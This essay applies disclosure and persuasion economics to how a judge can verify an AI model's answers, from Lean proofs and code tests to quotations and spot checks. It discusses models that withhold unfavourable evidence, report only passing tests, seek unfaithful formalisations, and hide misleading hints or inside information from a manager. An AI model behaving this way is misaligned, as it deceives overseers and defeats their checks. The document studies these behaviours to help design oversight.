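Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and whose commission rises with the amount the buyer purchases. The salesman can conceal data but can't misreport it. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase in every *sequential equilibrium*, a kind of equilibrium where the buyer must respond sensibly to every possible report, even an unexpected one. Without that requirement, there could also be an equilibrium like babbling, in which the buyer ignores all reports, even proof of quality, and the salesman has no reason to make useful ones.

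Milgrom's proof does not need the rounds in the table. In the example with five scores, the model can always prove its score, so in equilibrium the judge's trust is never lower than that score. Bayes' rule also makes trust equal the score on average. If trust were ever higher than the score, its average would be too high, so trust must equal the score every time.

### Where the proof uses each assumption

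The argument depends on five conditions:

- The judge knows that the model holds the evidence. Otherwise, silence might come from a model that has a score of 4 but no proof of it, and trust after silence would not fall to 0.
- Disclosure is free. The model proves a score of 1 to gain half a point of trust, and it wouldn't pay more than half a point to do so. A small cost is harmless, however. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unraveling fails only if the cost is large enough to outweigh the benefit of disclosure for some senders.
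- Fakes are impossible. If a model with a 0 could produce the proof of a 4, the proof would be cheap talk. Evidence must also be precise enough. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that the classical result can break down if some senders have no message that separates them from all the others.
- The judge knows which way the model wants to push. The judge treats silence as bad news because the model wants more trust. If the model might want less, silence could be hiding a 4.
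- The judge draws the sceptical inference. If the judge kept giving silent models a trust of 2, a model with a 0 or a 1 would stay silent and be overrated.

Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He notes that his model assumes the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", which is a strong version of the first condition.

### Why the size of the disagreement doesn't matter

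In Crawford and Sobel's game, a larger bias b leaves the judge with less information. Suppose the model in that game can prove x, the probability that its answer is correct. If it sends the same message for several values of x, the judge's estimate is their average, which is below the highest of them. When x is that highest value, the model gains by proving it, because proof raises the estimate to x and the model wants an estimate above x. The same reasoning then applies to the highest remaining value, and so on down to the lowest.

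This result holds for any positive b, whether 0.01 or 10. The judge needs to know the direction of the bias but not its size. At b = 0.12, the variance of the judge's error falls from 0.035 under the best cheap talk to zero. The model's expected loss also falls, from 0.050 to 0.014, which it could otherwise reach only by committing to honesty.

The result holds only if the model benefits from distinguishing itself from worse cases. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which this condition fails. A buyer gains nothing by proving to a monopolist how much she values a product, because the monopolist then charges exactly that amount. A model that benefits when the judge accepts its answers is more like Milgrom's salesman, who wants to be believed.

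### Accepting or rejecting an answer

In the running example, suppose the model can prove any correct answer. If it never proved anything, an unproven answer would be correct with probability 0.7, which is below the 0.8 the judge requires. If it proved some of its correct answers, the rest would be even less likely to be correct. The judge therefore rejects unproven answers, and the model has to prove its correct ones to get them accepted. The judge accepts exactly the 70% that are correct and gains 0.7 per question, compared with nothing under cheap talk.

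The judge also doesn't need to estimate α, the probability that the model is honest. A harmful model could withhold the proofs of its correct answers, denying the judge the gain, but it couldn't get a wrong answer accepted. The judge's worst possible payoff is therefore 0 per question, whereas trusting a harmful model without proof loses 1.2.

A better track record can weaken the model's incentive to disclose. If the model were right 90% of the time, the judge would accept unproven answers, and the model would have no reason to prove any. The judge would then do no better than with cheap talk. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) explains that the classical result assumes a buyer who can choose any quantity, so the seller earns more whenever the buyer's opinion of the product improves. If the buyer can only say yes or no, a high-quality seller may not mind being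 grouped with worse ones as long as the buyer says yes.

Vague evidence can cause the same problem. Suppose again that x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and that the model can prove any true statement about it. Whenever x is 0.6 or more, the model proves only that it is at least 0.6. The average x is then 0.8, just enough for the judge to accept. The model gets 40% of its answers accepted, but the judge gains nothing. A model with x = 0.95 could prove more but has no reason to, because its answer is already accepted. Titova and Zhang show that when the decision is yes or no and the range of possible states is rich, a sender with verifiable evidence can do as well as one that commits to a reporting policy in advance.

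Both cases have another equilibrium that is better for the judge. If the judge accepts only a proof of correctness, or a proof that x is at least 0.8, the model supplies that proof whenever it can. Anything weaker then comes only from models that couldn't meet the standard, so the judge is right to reject it. A judge making a yes-or-no decision should therefore state the required standard of proof before the model answers.

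### Language models that can omit but not lie

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested language models in a game that mixes checkable and uncheckable claims. The sender sees a list of attributes hidden from the receiver, such as those of a job applicant or a used car, and benefits if the receiver overrates some of them. In one experiment, they paired Grok 4.1 Fast as sender with GPT-5 mini as receiver and varied only the rules. Under cheap talk, the receiver could check nothing, while under disclosure it learned the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

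The sender fabricated and exaggerated much more under cheap talk. Disclosure largely eliminated fabrication, but the sender left out more and revealed mainly the favourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk.

The evidence therefore helped, but full unraveling didn't occur, probably in part because the receiver didn't draw the sceptical inference. It was less pessimistic about omitted attributes under disclosure than under cheap talk, although omissions should arouse more suspicion under disclosure. The sender's incentives may also have contributed, since the basic game charges a fee for every claim and rewards accuracy on some attributes. Neither model had trained in the game, so the experiment can't show how repeated play would change the results.

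### Which parts of an AI explanation count as evidence

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) applies Grossman and Milgrom's argument to AI answers and warns that an output can signal competence without being accurate. Something that looks like a proof or a citation is cheap talk until the judge, or a tool the judge trusts, has checked it. Even after a successful check, the judge has to ask exactly what the check established.

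| Part of the explanation | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof that passes a checker | The formal statement is true | Whether that statement matches the question |
| Code that passes the judge's own tests | The code works on those tests | Whether it works on other inputs |
| Exact quotation from a source the judge holds | The source contains those words | Whether the source is right and the passage is representative |
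| Reported confidence | Nothing by itself | Whether similar reports have been accurate |
| Account of how the model reached the answer | Nothing by itself | Whether the account is true and the reasoning sound |

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a trust bottleneck in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result. Lean, a widely used program that checks formal proofs, addresses this problem. But Lean checks statements written in its own language, so someone has to translate the question into that language.

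*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the statement false, so no sound checker would accept a proof of it. The last reverses the order of "for every" and "there exists", so it means only that for each point in the set, some point has a value at least as high. This is trivial because the point itself qualifies. Lean would accept a proof of this version, and a judge who couldn't read the formal statement might think the model had proved the real theorem.

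The most dangerous error for a judge is what *FaithformBench* (2026) calls *silent correction*, in which the translation turns a false claim into a true formal statement. *LeanSide* (2026) reports this error in a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system fixed it because the statement wouldn't compile otherwise.

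If a tenth of wrong answers in the running example got through in this way, the judge's gain would fall from 0.7 to 0.58. That loss might be tolerable if the errors were accidental, but a model that benefits when its answers are accepted has an incentive to look for such translations. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions that forbid an AI system from weakening the claim, adding axioms or choosing definitions that make it trivially true, but the system may not follow them. It is safer for the judge to set the formal statement and the permitted axioms first and let the model supply only the proof.

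Passing a test proves only that the code works on that test. If a faulty program fails on 5% of inputs, 50 random tests will expose it about 92% of the time. If it fails on one input in a million, the same number of tests will almost certainly miss it. The judge should choose the tests, because a model that knows them in advance can write code that handles only those cases.

A formal proof about code can cover far more inputs, but the judge still has to read the theorem. In a March talk, de Moura (2026, *Lean*) described how a general-purpose AI had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct "for every possible input." The theorem he showed in a May talk covers only inputs smaller than a gigabyte. It guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but not that the compressed file is smaller.

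*Quotations.* A judge who has the source can search it for the quoted words, so the model can't invent a quotation without being caught, but the model can still choose which words to quote. Milgrom analysed a similar problem, in which a salesman has N independent pieces of data and a buyer can take in only k of them. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

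Suppose a source has ten passages, and the support each gives to the answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best three will average about 0.82, although the average passage offers only 0.5. A judge should therefore expect three strong quotations even from a source that gives the answer only middling support. The judge can learn more by choosing which passages to read, or by asking for the strongest passage *against* the answer and then searching for a stronger one.

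The judge can't observe how the model reached its answer, so the model's account of that process is cheap talk, although the judge may be able to check individual steps. Even a valid proof of the answer doesn't confirm the account. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that a formal proof may reach the same conclusion as a written argument without following the argument's reasoning. In that case, the judge can trust the conclusion but not the written argument for it.

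*Reported confidence.* Grossman's paper suggests one way to back a stated probability, which is with something like a warranty. A seller who can't prove quality can offer a warranty that pays out if the product fails. In his model, sellers of every quality offer a full warranty, because buyers take anything less as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. Buyers therefore can't learn the product's quality from the warranty, but it protects them if the product turns out to be bad.

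In the running example, a full warranty would pay the judge 5 for each accepted answer that proved wrong, turning the loss of 4 into a gain of 1, the same as for a correct answer. The judge could then accept every answer without knowing which were right. A model can't make that payment itself, but its developer could, if both sides eventually find out whether the answer was correct.

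## When a model can withhold evidence without giving itself away

A judge can treat a model's silence as a sign of unfavorable evidence only if a model with favorable evidence would have shown it. But a model might withhold favorable evidence for ordinary reasons, and each of these reasons makes it harder for the judge to tell when a silent model is hiding unfavorable evidence.

### When there may be no evidence to show

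In the last section's example with five reliability scores, suppose the model can prove its score only half the time and the judge can't tell when it can. A model that can prove a 2, 3 or 4 still does so. A model that could prove a 0 or a 1 stays silent, and the judge can't distinguish it from a model that has a 4 and no proof. Silent models have an average score of about 1.57, so a model with a 1 would lose trust by proving it.

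Unraveling therefore stops partway. The economist Ronald Dye described this effect in 1985, for investors who don't know whether a company's manager has any information to disclose. The more often evidence exists, the fewer scores the model benefits from hiding. If the model could prove its score 90% of the time, it would hide only a 0, and the judge's trust after silence would fall to 0.71.

In the running example, let q be the share of correct answers that the model can prove. With the usual prior of 0.7, the proofs are worth 0.7q to the judge, so the judge benefits even when q is small.

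With a better model, a small q can be worth nothing. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and proves whatever it can. An unproven answer is then correct with probability

0.9(1 − q) / (0.9(1 − q) + 0.1),

which stays above 0.8 until q exceeds about 0.56. Below that level, the judge accepts unproven answers as well as proven ones and earns 0.5 per question, the same as without any proofs. For any prior p above 0.8, evidence helps this judge only if q is above (5p − 4)/p.

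| Share of answers that are correct | Judge's payoff without evidence | Share of correct answers the model must be able to prove before evidence helps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | any |
| 90% | 0.50 | 56% |
| 95% | 0.75 | 79% |
| 99% | 0.95 | 96% |

Announcing a standard of proof in advance, as the last section recommended, can leave the judge worse off here. If the model is right 90% of the time but can prove only half of its correct answers, a judge who insists on proof has an expected payoff of 0.45, less than the 0.5 from accepting every answer.

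When a model is more capable, its failure to give a proof can be harder to interpret. If its accuracy rises from 70% to 95% while it can still prove 60% of its correct answers, the probability that an unproven answer is correct rises from 48% to 88%. The judge also becomes less able to tell when a proof should exist. For example, few people know how hard it would be to write a machine-checkable proof of a new theorem in algebraic geometry, whereas a claimed factor of a number is obviously easy to check.

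On the other hand, a better model may find more proofs. If the model with 95% accuracy could prove 95% of its correct answers, an answer without a proof would be only 49% likely to be right. The judge can still treat a missing proof as evidence against an answer if the model's ability to prove answers keeps up with its ability to find them.

One remedy is to ask questions whose correct answers always come with evidence the judge can check, such as a solution to a set of equations that can be substituted back in. The model then has no legitimate reason to leave the evidence out, but most questions aren't like this. The judge could also ask for a record of the model's search for a proof, though the record wouldn't show whether the model had searched as hard as it could.

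### When evidence costs more than it is worth

Proofs take effort and computing time. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 studied what happens when disclosure has a cost, c. Suppose again that x, the probability that the answer is correct, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The model's payoff is the judge's estimate of x, minus c if it discloses proof of x. If the model discloses only when x is above some cutoff t, the judge's estimate after silence is t/2. At the cutoff, the model must be indifferent between paying for the proof and staying silent:

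t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

With c = 0.1, the model stays silent whenever x is below 0.2, and the judge's estimate after silence is 0.1. Once c reaches 0.5, the model never proves anything. (A small cost did no harm in the example with five scores because neighbouring scores were a full point apart.)

At c = 0.1, the judge's average error variance is about 0.0007, compared with 0.035 for the best cheap talk at a bias of 0.12. A rule requiring proof every time would remove this error, but the model would have to prove another fifth of its answers. Mandatory disclosure is therefore a poor remedy when c is low and everyone knows its value.

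The judge has a harder problem when the cost of disclosure varies and only the model knows it. *Random Disclosure Costs* uses such a cost to represent the various reasons a sender might withhold verifiable evidence. The judge can't tell whether a proof is missing because it would cost too much to write or because none exists. In the running example, q becomes the share of correct answers that the model can prove at a cost below what acceptance is worth to it, and the thresholds in the table still apply.

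*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that greater uncertainty in the audience can make disclosure less likely if the audience processes what it reads with some error. Economists usually expect the opposite, because each disclosure conveys more to a more uncertain audience for the same cost. In the paper's model, disclosure is complete when uncertainty is very high or very low, but an increase in uncertainty makes disclosure less likely while the uncertainty is smaller than the processing error. An AI may therefore give fewer proofs to a judge who makes errors in reading them.

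### What a missing proof file means

A large release of AI mathematics shows that missing evidence can be hard to interpret. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report that another 14 needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

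None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that missing code is a warning sign, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have been in one without it.

A manuscript might lack code because its proof is wrong and no faithful Lean version would pass, but there are also several innocent reasons. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them, and Xena had the impression that OpenAI published while some were still unfinished. Lean's main library also doesn't yet include some definitions needed to state theorems in certain areas of mathematics. One attempt just to *state* the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra code.

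How much a reader should worry about missing code depends on how many manuscripts include it. Suppose 90% of the manuscripts are correct, including all of the 45% that come with code. A manuscript without code is then 82% likely to be correct, only 8 points below the average. If 85% came with code, again all correct, a manuscript without it would be only 33% likely to be correct.

The same missing file is therefore more informative where disclosure is normal. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each of the ten results OpenAI released in August came with a Lean certificate, so an eleventh without one would have stood out. A manuscript without code did not stand out in October, because many others lacked code too.

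OpenAI gave readers some help with this inference by warning, in notes accompanying the release, that some results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). But the warning covers that whole group, so it doesn't help a reader judge a particular manuscript.

Readers can also overestimate what an included file covers. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main result, so a reader who assumed it did would mistake a partial disclosure for a full one.

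A journal could require Lean code for every result. This would make a missing file much more suspicious, but it would also delay or exclude correct results that take a lot of work to formalise. A milder rule would have the developer label each manuscript without code as "not attempted", "in progress" or "attempted without success". These labels would separate innocent reasons for missing code from worrying ones, but they are cheap talk unless something like a log of the attempts backs them up.

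### Showing only the tests that passed

A model can also mislead a judge with genuine evidence by running many tests and reporting only the ones that went well. Suppose a correct answer always passes a certain kind of test and a wrong one passes 20% of the time. If the judge knows that the model ran only one test and the answer passed, the probability that the answer is correct rises from 0.7 to 0.92. Accepting after a pass is worth 0.46 per question.

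If the model can run ten such tests in private, a wrong answer has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least once. A report of one pass then raises the judge's probability that the answer is right only to 0.72. A judge who thinks there was only one test will accept the answer and lose 0.37 per question. Four hidden attempts are enough to bring the probability just below the 0.8 the judge requires.

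The extra tests would be very useful if the model reported them all, because a wrong answer passes ten out of ten only about once in ten million tries.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse a sender who runs one public experiment and can then run more in private, disclosing whichever results it likes. In their example, the receiver takes an action worth 0 to the sender if the probability that the state is good is below 1/3, an action worth 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and an action worth 3 if it is above 2/3. Suppose the public experiment leaves that probability at 1/2. The sender would like to run a conclusive private test and disclose only a good result, which would raise its payoff from 2 to 3 whenever the state is good.

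But a receiver who suspects this will treat a missing second result as evidence against the good state. If the sender more likely than not had a conclusive test available, the chance that the state is good falls below 1/3, and the receiver picks 0. The receiver is just as suspicious of a sender who ran no second test.

Dai and colleagues show that hidden experiments damage the sender's credibility only when the receiver doesn't know how many the sender could run. If the receiver knows the limit is ten, for example, the sender can run ten experiments, even pointless ones, and disclose every result to prove that there are no others. A developer could get the same effect by giving a model a test environment that permits exactly ten runs, but only if the model can't test its answer anywhere else. A large AI company can also afford an enormous number of attempts, and outsiders can't easily observe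 what its limit is.

Companies vary in what they reveal about their attempts. When OpenAI released its ten results in August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. It published figures in October. Leech and colleagues put the total at 372 problems solved or partly solved out of about 4,000, but note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used and a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI said that some of its earlier submissions to First Proof, a mathematics challenge, were "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment."

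Selection matters only for the manuscripts without a complete formal proof, since a formally proved theorem is true however many attempts the model made. If the model had written a plausible but flawed proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve, and OpenAI's screening had let 1% of those through, about 36 of the 372 released results would be wrong. Nobody outside the company can tell how close this is to what happened, since the model may have given up on most of the unsolved problems.

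The most reliable remedy is for the judge to choose the test and run it once, after the model has committed to an answer. That restores the 0.46. If the judge can't run tests, the next most reliable remedy is a log of every attempt, but it misses any attempt made outside it. A duty to report results changes what the judge can infer from a missing result only if someone enforces it. Medicine has long had this problem. American law requires companies to report the results of many clinical trials, yet Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9% of 4,209 such trials met the one-year deadline.

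### Judges who aren't suspicious enough

Even when the model has evidence and loses nothing by showing it, the judge has to treat missing evidence as a sign that the answer may be wrong. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and can prove every correct answer. If most judges insist on proof, the model supplies it whenever it can, so every unproven answer is wrong. A judge who relies on the model's overall record accepts those answers too, and earns 0.5 per question, while the judges who insist on proof earn 0.9. The first judge would have earned the same 0.5 if the model had never proved anything.

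In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory game where senders could disclose private information or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Unravelling therefore failed largely because senders were responding sensibly to receivers who could be fooled.

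The receivers lacked scepticism when they got no repeated feedback, which suggests that feedback could help. A judge who regularly learns whether unproven answers were right can discover what it means when a model offers no evidence, without working through the theory. Judges need this feedback most when the model is far more capable than they are, but in that case they may never find out which answers were right.

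Large language models are reasonably good at updating on evidence they can see, but this doesn't show that a model acting as judge would reach the sceptical conclusion when evidence is withheld. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play the court in cases built from old London trial records. The larger models' beliefs were moderately correlated with what Bayes' rule predicts. But the court eventually saw every piece of evidence, so the models never had to infer anything from missing evidence.

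The results are less encouraging where there are gaps. In an experiment described in the last section, GPT-5 mini became *less* pessimistic about omitted facts when the rules made omission more suspicious. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar problem with judges that had to spot outdated documents. When the accompanying record stated only that it listed no replacement for a document, the judges caught fewer outdated ones. The statement was true because the record was missing some links, but the judges seem to have taken the lack of a listed replacement as a sign that the document was current.

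Judges can also give too little weight to opposing evidence that they have already found. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), language models listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Some claims had conflicting evidence, so the right verdict was that it pointed both ways. When judges picked a side anyway, they had usually listed evidence against it, though the rates were lowest for the two open-weight judges, at 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A judge that overrides evidence on its own list is unlikely to make much allowance for evidence that someone has withheld from it.

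Telling judges to be more suspicious may not be enough, because suspicion doesn't supply the missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had three language models decide whether 1,100 claims had support, with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, was 57–59% without the document and 78–80% with it. A more capable judge didn't make up for the missing source. Without it, the judges were often too suspicious and wrongly flagged 43% of the supported claims, compared with 15% when they had it. This doesn't test the unraveling argument, because nobody was strategically hiding the document, but it shows that a judge can be suspicious and still be bad at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

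A fixed rule, such as rejecting any answer without a proof, spares the judge from interpreting silence. It works well where correct answers nearly always have proofs and badly where they often don't. The judge must also be willing to follow the rule when an unproven answer looks convincing.

### Omissions with no motive

So far the model has stayed silent because it had no evidence, or because disclosure was too burdensome or would have hurt it. Language models also leave out information they have, even when sharing it would be no burden and would help them do their job.

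In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied models acting as customer-service agents for shops, airlines and a phone. The agent could see policies and database records that the customer couldn't. In some runs, the researchers made the agent write private notes to itself before each step. This lowered the success rate in 10 of 15 combinations of model and setting and raised it in the other five.

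In one example, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without the private notes, the agent explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to leave the order alone. With the notes, the agent asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the restriction, and the customer agreed. The omission made the agent fail the task, so it had nothing to gain from leaving the restriction out.

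To test whether missing information caused such failures, Li and colleagues paired 214 failed runs with successful runs of the same task. They inserted information that appeared only in the successful run into the agent's last message before it changed the database, then let the conversation continue. The agent's first change was then correct in 11.7% of the cases where it had been wrong. Simply making the message longer corrected 6.1%, and adding material from the agent's own private notes corrected 6.5%. The notes from a failed run evidently didn't contain much of what the customer needed.

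The effect on the final outcome was much smaller. Adding the missing information turned 20.3% of failed runs into successes, compared with 19.0% for a longer message. That difference is well within the variation between repeated trials. The customer was also a language model, GPT-4.1, and real customers might have asked about the restriction. The experiment supports the claim that omissions cause some wrong actions, but it doesn't explain most failures.

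In the failed runs, the agent most often didn't correct a customer's false belief about the situation or didn't mention a rule that limited what the customer could do. In both cases the agent left out unwelcome news, so a judge who noticed only this pattern could easily mistake a careless agent for a self-interested one.

Careless omissions also make a missing proof weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and can prove 70% of its correct answers. Its proofs are then worth 0.13 per question to the judge. If the model accidentally omits a quarter of them, only 52.5% of its correct answers come with a proof. That is below the 56% threshold, so the proofs become worthless to this judge even though the model isn't deliberately withholding any.

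It is often hard to tell whether a particular omission had a motive. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer of one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its private reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither place. These figures would fit a model that avoids admitting to bad reasons as well as one that has learned to write short, tidy answers.

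Varying what the reader already knows can separate the two explanations. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) did this with a story in which an AI trader receives a tip about a merger, trades on it, and later has to say whether it had inside information. The models' preference for the false answer was stronger when their manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for a Gemma model and 13 for a Qwen model, even though the payoff was the same in both versions. Mere carelessness would not depend on what the manager knew. The size of the effect varied with the story's framing, and a follow-up on the exact wording was inconclusive.

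Asking for the information helps somewhat when omissions are careless. Li and colleagues added an instruction telling agents to disclose relevant facts, rules, options and consequences before asking customers to decide. Among agents that had to write private notes, the success rate rose from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Without the notes, the gains were smaller, at 2.8 and 0.2 points.

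A general instruction like this relies on the model to recognise what the reader doesn't know. A direct question, such as "Does cancelling the hose affect anything else in the order?", is harder to overlook, and a model can then hide the answer only by refusing or lying. But the customer has to suspect a problem with the order before asking about it, and a judge who knows much less than the model often won't know which question to ask.

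## Explanations the judge can check only in part

A judge who can't tell what a model has left out can still test some of what it has written. For example, the judge may be able to redo the arithmetic in a financial forecast but not assess the assumptions behind it. Most explanations similarly combine parts that a given judge can use as evidence with parts that are cheap talk to that judge.

### A check that catches some wrong answers

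Let d be the share of wrong answers that the judge's check catches, and suppose that every correct answer passes. (In Cai and Wang's game, d stood for the gap between what the sender and the receiver wanted.) The model only wants acceptance, so it always says that its answer is correct. In the running example, a judge who accepts whatever passes gains 0.7 from correct answers and loses 4 on each wrong one that gets through. The expected payoff is

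0.7 − 1.2(1 − d) = 1.2d − 0.5,

which is positive only if d is above 0.42. A weaker check is worthless to this judge, because even an answer that passes is less than 80% likely to be correct.

The threshold was also 0.42 for a model that is honest with probability α and otherwise always says "correct". The two cases match because an honest model admits its wrong answers, while a check catches them. Either way, the judge accepts all the correct answers and some share of the wrong ones, and only the size of that share affects the payoff. If α and d are both 0.25, neither safeguard is enough alone, but together they let through 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of wrong answers, which is just under the 58% this judge can tolerate.

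The match holds only on average. If the model is dishonest, all its wrong answers go undetected, whereas a check that works independently on each question catches about its usual share of them in any large batch.

Real checks also fail some correct answers. If this one failed 10% of them, d would have to exceed 0.475.

### Why a better model gets checked less

When the prior p is above 0.8, the judge would accept answers even without the check. The check then helps only by stopping wrong answers, so it is worth 4(1 − p)d.

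| Share of answers that are correct | Value of a check that catches half of wrong answers | Value of a check that catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Checking takes time, so a sensible judge stops when the expected benefit no longer justifies the effort. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong answers, and the effort lowers the judge's payoff by 0.05. When the model is right 98% of the time, catching errors raises the judge's average payoff by 0.072, so the judge checks. At 99% the gain is only 0.036, so the judge stops, and the share of questions on which the judge accepts a wrong answer rises from 0.2% to 1%. The judge's average payoff per question still rises from 0.92 to 0.95 because of the saved effort. A patient or an employer who is harmed by the errors but doesn't do the checking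 is worse off.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a formal model of this conflict between a worker who uses AI and the institution that employs the worker. In their model, the worker's gain from checking is

(AI's error rate) × (chance of catching an error) × (net value of redoing the task) − (cost of checking).

The gain shrinks as the AI improves. They prove that AI access can lower the quality of even a perfectly rational worker's output, and that a better AI can make this worse for people who are poor at spotting its errors. For example, under their default payoffs, suppose a worker gets 75% of tasks right at an effort cost of 1 and can't detect AI errors at all. This worker does the task personally if the AI is right 65% of the time, but hands it over to save effort if the AI improves to 70%, so the success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

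Huang and colleagues illustrated how to estimate these quantities with data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI but, according to the model, caught only about 9% of its errors. One person and 38 cases can't establish much, but a d of 0.09 would be far too low for the judge in the running example.

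Hila describes how a user gets into this position over repeated use. How closely users examine AI answers depends on how competent the model seems, how many errors they notice, and how burdensome checking is. Users who care most about output tend to settle into accepting answers by default. A user who checks less also notices fewer errors, and so has less reason to start checking again.

The judge's decision to stop checking also changes what training rewards. Suppose the model can raise its accuracy from 90% to 99% by taking extra care, which uses more computation. If the judge never checks, the care earns no extra acceptances, so training for acceptance gives the model no reason to keep taking it. If accuracy then falls to 90%, checking is worth 0.36 and the judge starts checking again. Economists call this an inspection game. In equilibrium, if care doesn't take too much computation, the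 judge checks some answers at random and the model is careless just often enough to make checking worthwhile. With the figures above, 1.4% of answers are wrong in equilibrium. If each check reduced the judge's payoff by 0.04 instead of 0.05, that would fall to 1.1%.

Hila attributes the incentive to the companies that design AI systems rather than to the models. A company that profits from usage can gain more from fluency, confidence and flattery than from making answers easy to verify. Users may also face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each benefits from checking less but everyone suffers from the errors that spread as a result. The argument is theoretical and not backed by data, but it suggests that users can't be relied on to do the checking that keeps a model careful.

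However, easier checking can lead a sender to reveal less. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) analyses a sender who commits to one public message policy for many receivers, some of whom will make the effort to check. Messages that push beliefs to an extreme prompt more receivers to check, so when checking gets easier, the sender's best policy becomes less informative, and receivers who don't check learn less than before.

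### Choosing which part to check

The value of d also depends on whether the model can predict what the judge will check. Suppose a derivation has ten steps, a wrong answer contains exactly one faulty step, and the judge has time to check five. If the judge picks the five at random after the model has written the derivation, d is 0.5 and the check is worth 0.10. If the model can predict exactly which five the judge will pick, it can put the fault in one of the others, and d falls to zero.

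The judge may still gain by asking the model where to look. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request, whether or not it is justified. Whether the request is justified depends on two aspects. Only the speaker knows their values, and the listener can check at most one. The listener sets a rule in advance for what the speaker can say, which aspect to check in response, and when to accept.

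In a simple case of this problem, an AI model's answer depends on a data set and a method. The quality of each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the judge should accept the answer if the two qualities add up to at least 1. We assume for now that wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

A judge who ignores the model and checks the data should accept the answer if the data's quality is at least 0.5. This rule is wrong 25% of the time. Letting the model choose which aspect to check doesn't lower the error rate if the cutoff stays at 0.5, because the model picks the answer's stronger aspect and gets three quarters of its answers accepted. If the judge also raises the cutoff to 2/3, the error rate falls to about 17%.

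The cutoff is higher to correct for the model choosing what the judge checks. If the judge picks the data and finds a quality of 0.6, the method's quality could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so it has a 60% chance of reaching the 0.4 needed. If the model picked the data as its stronger side, the method's quality can be no higher than 0.6, and the chance is only 33%. When the model picks, the chance reaches one half at a checked quality of 2/3, so the judge is willing to follow the rule even without being bound to it.

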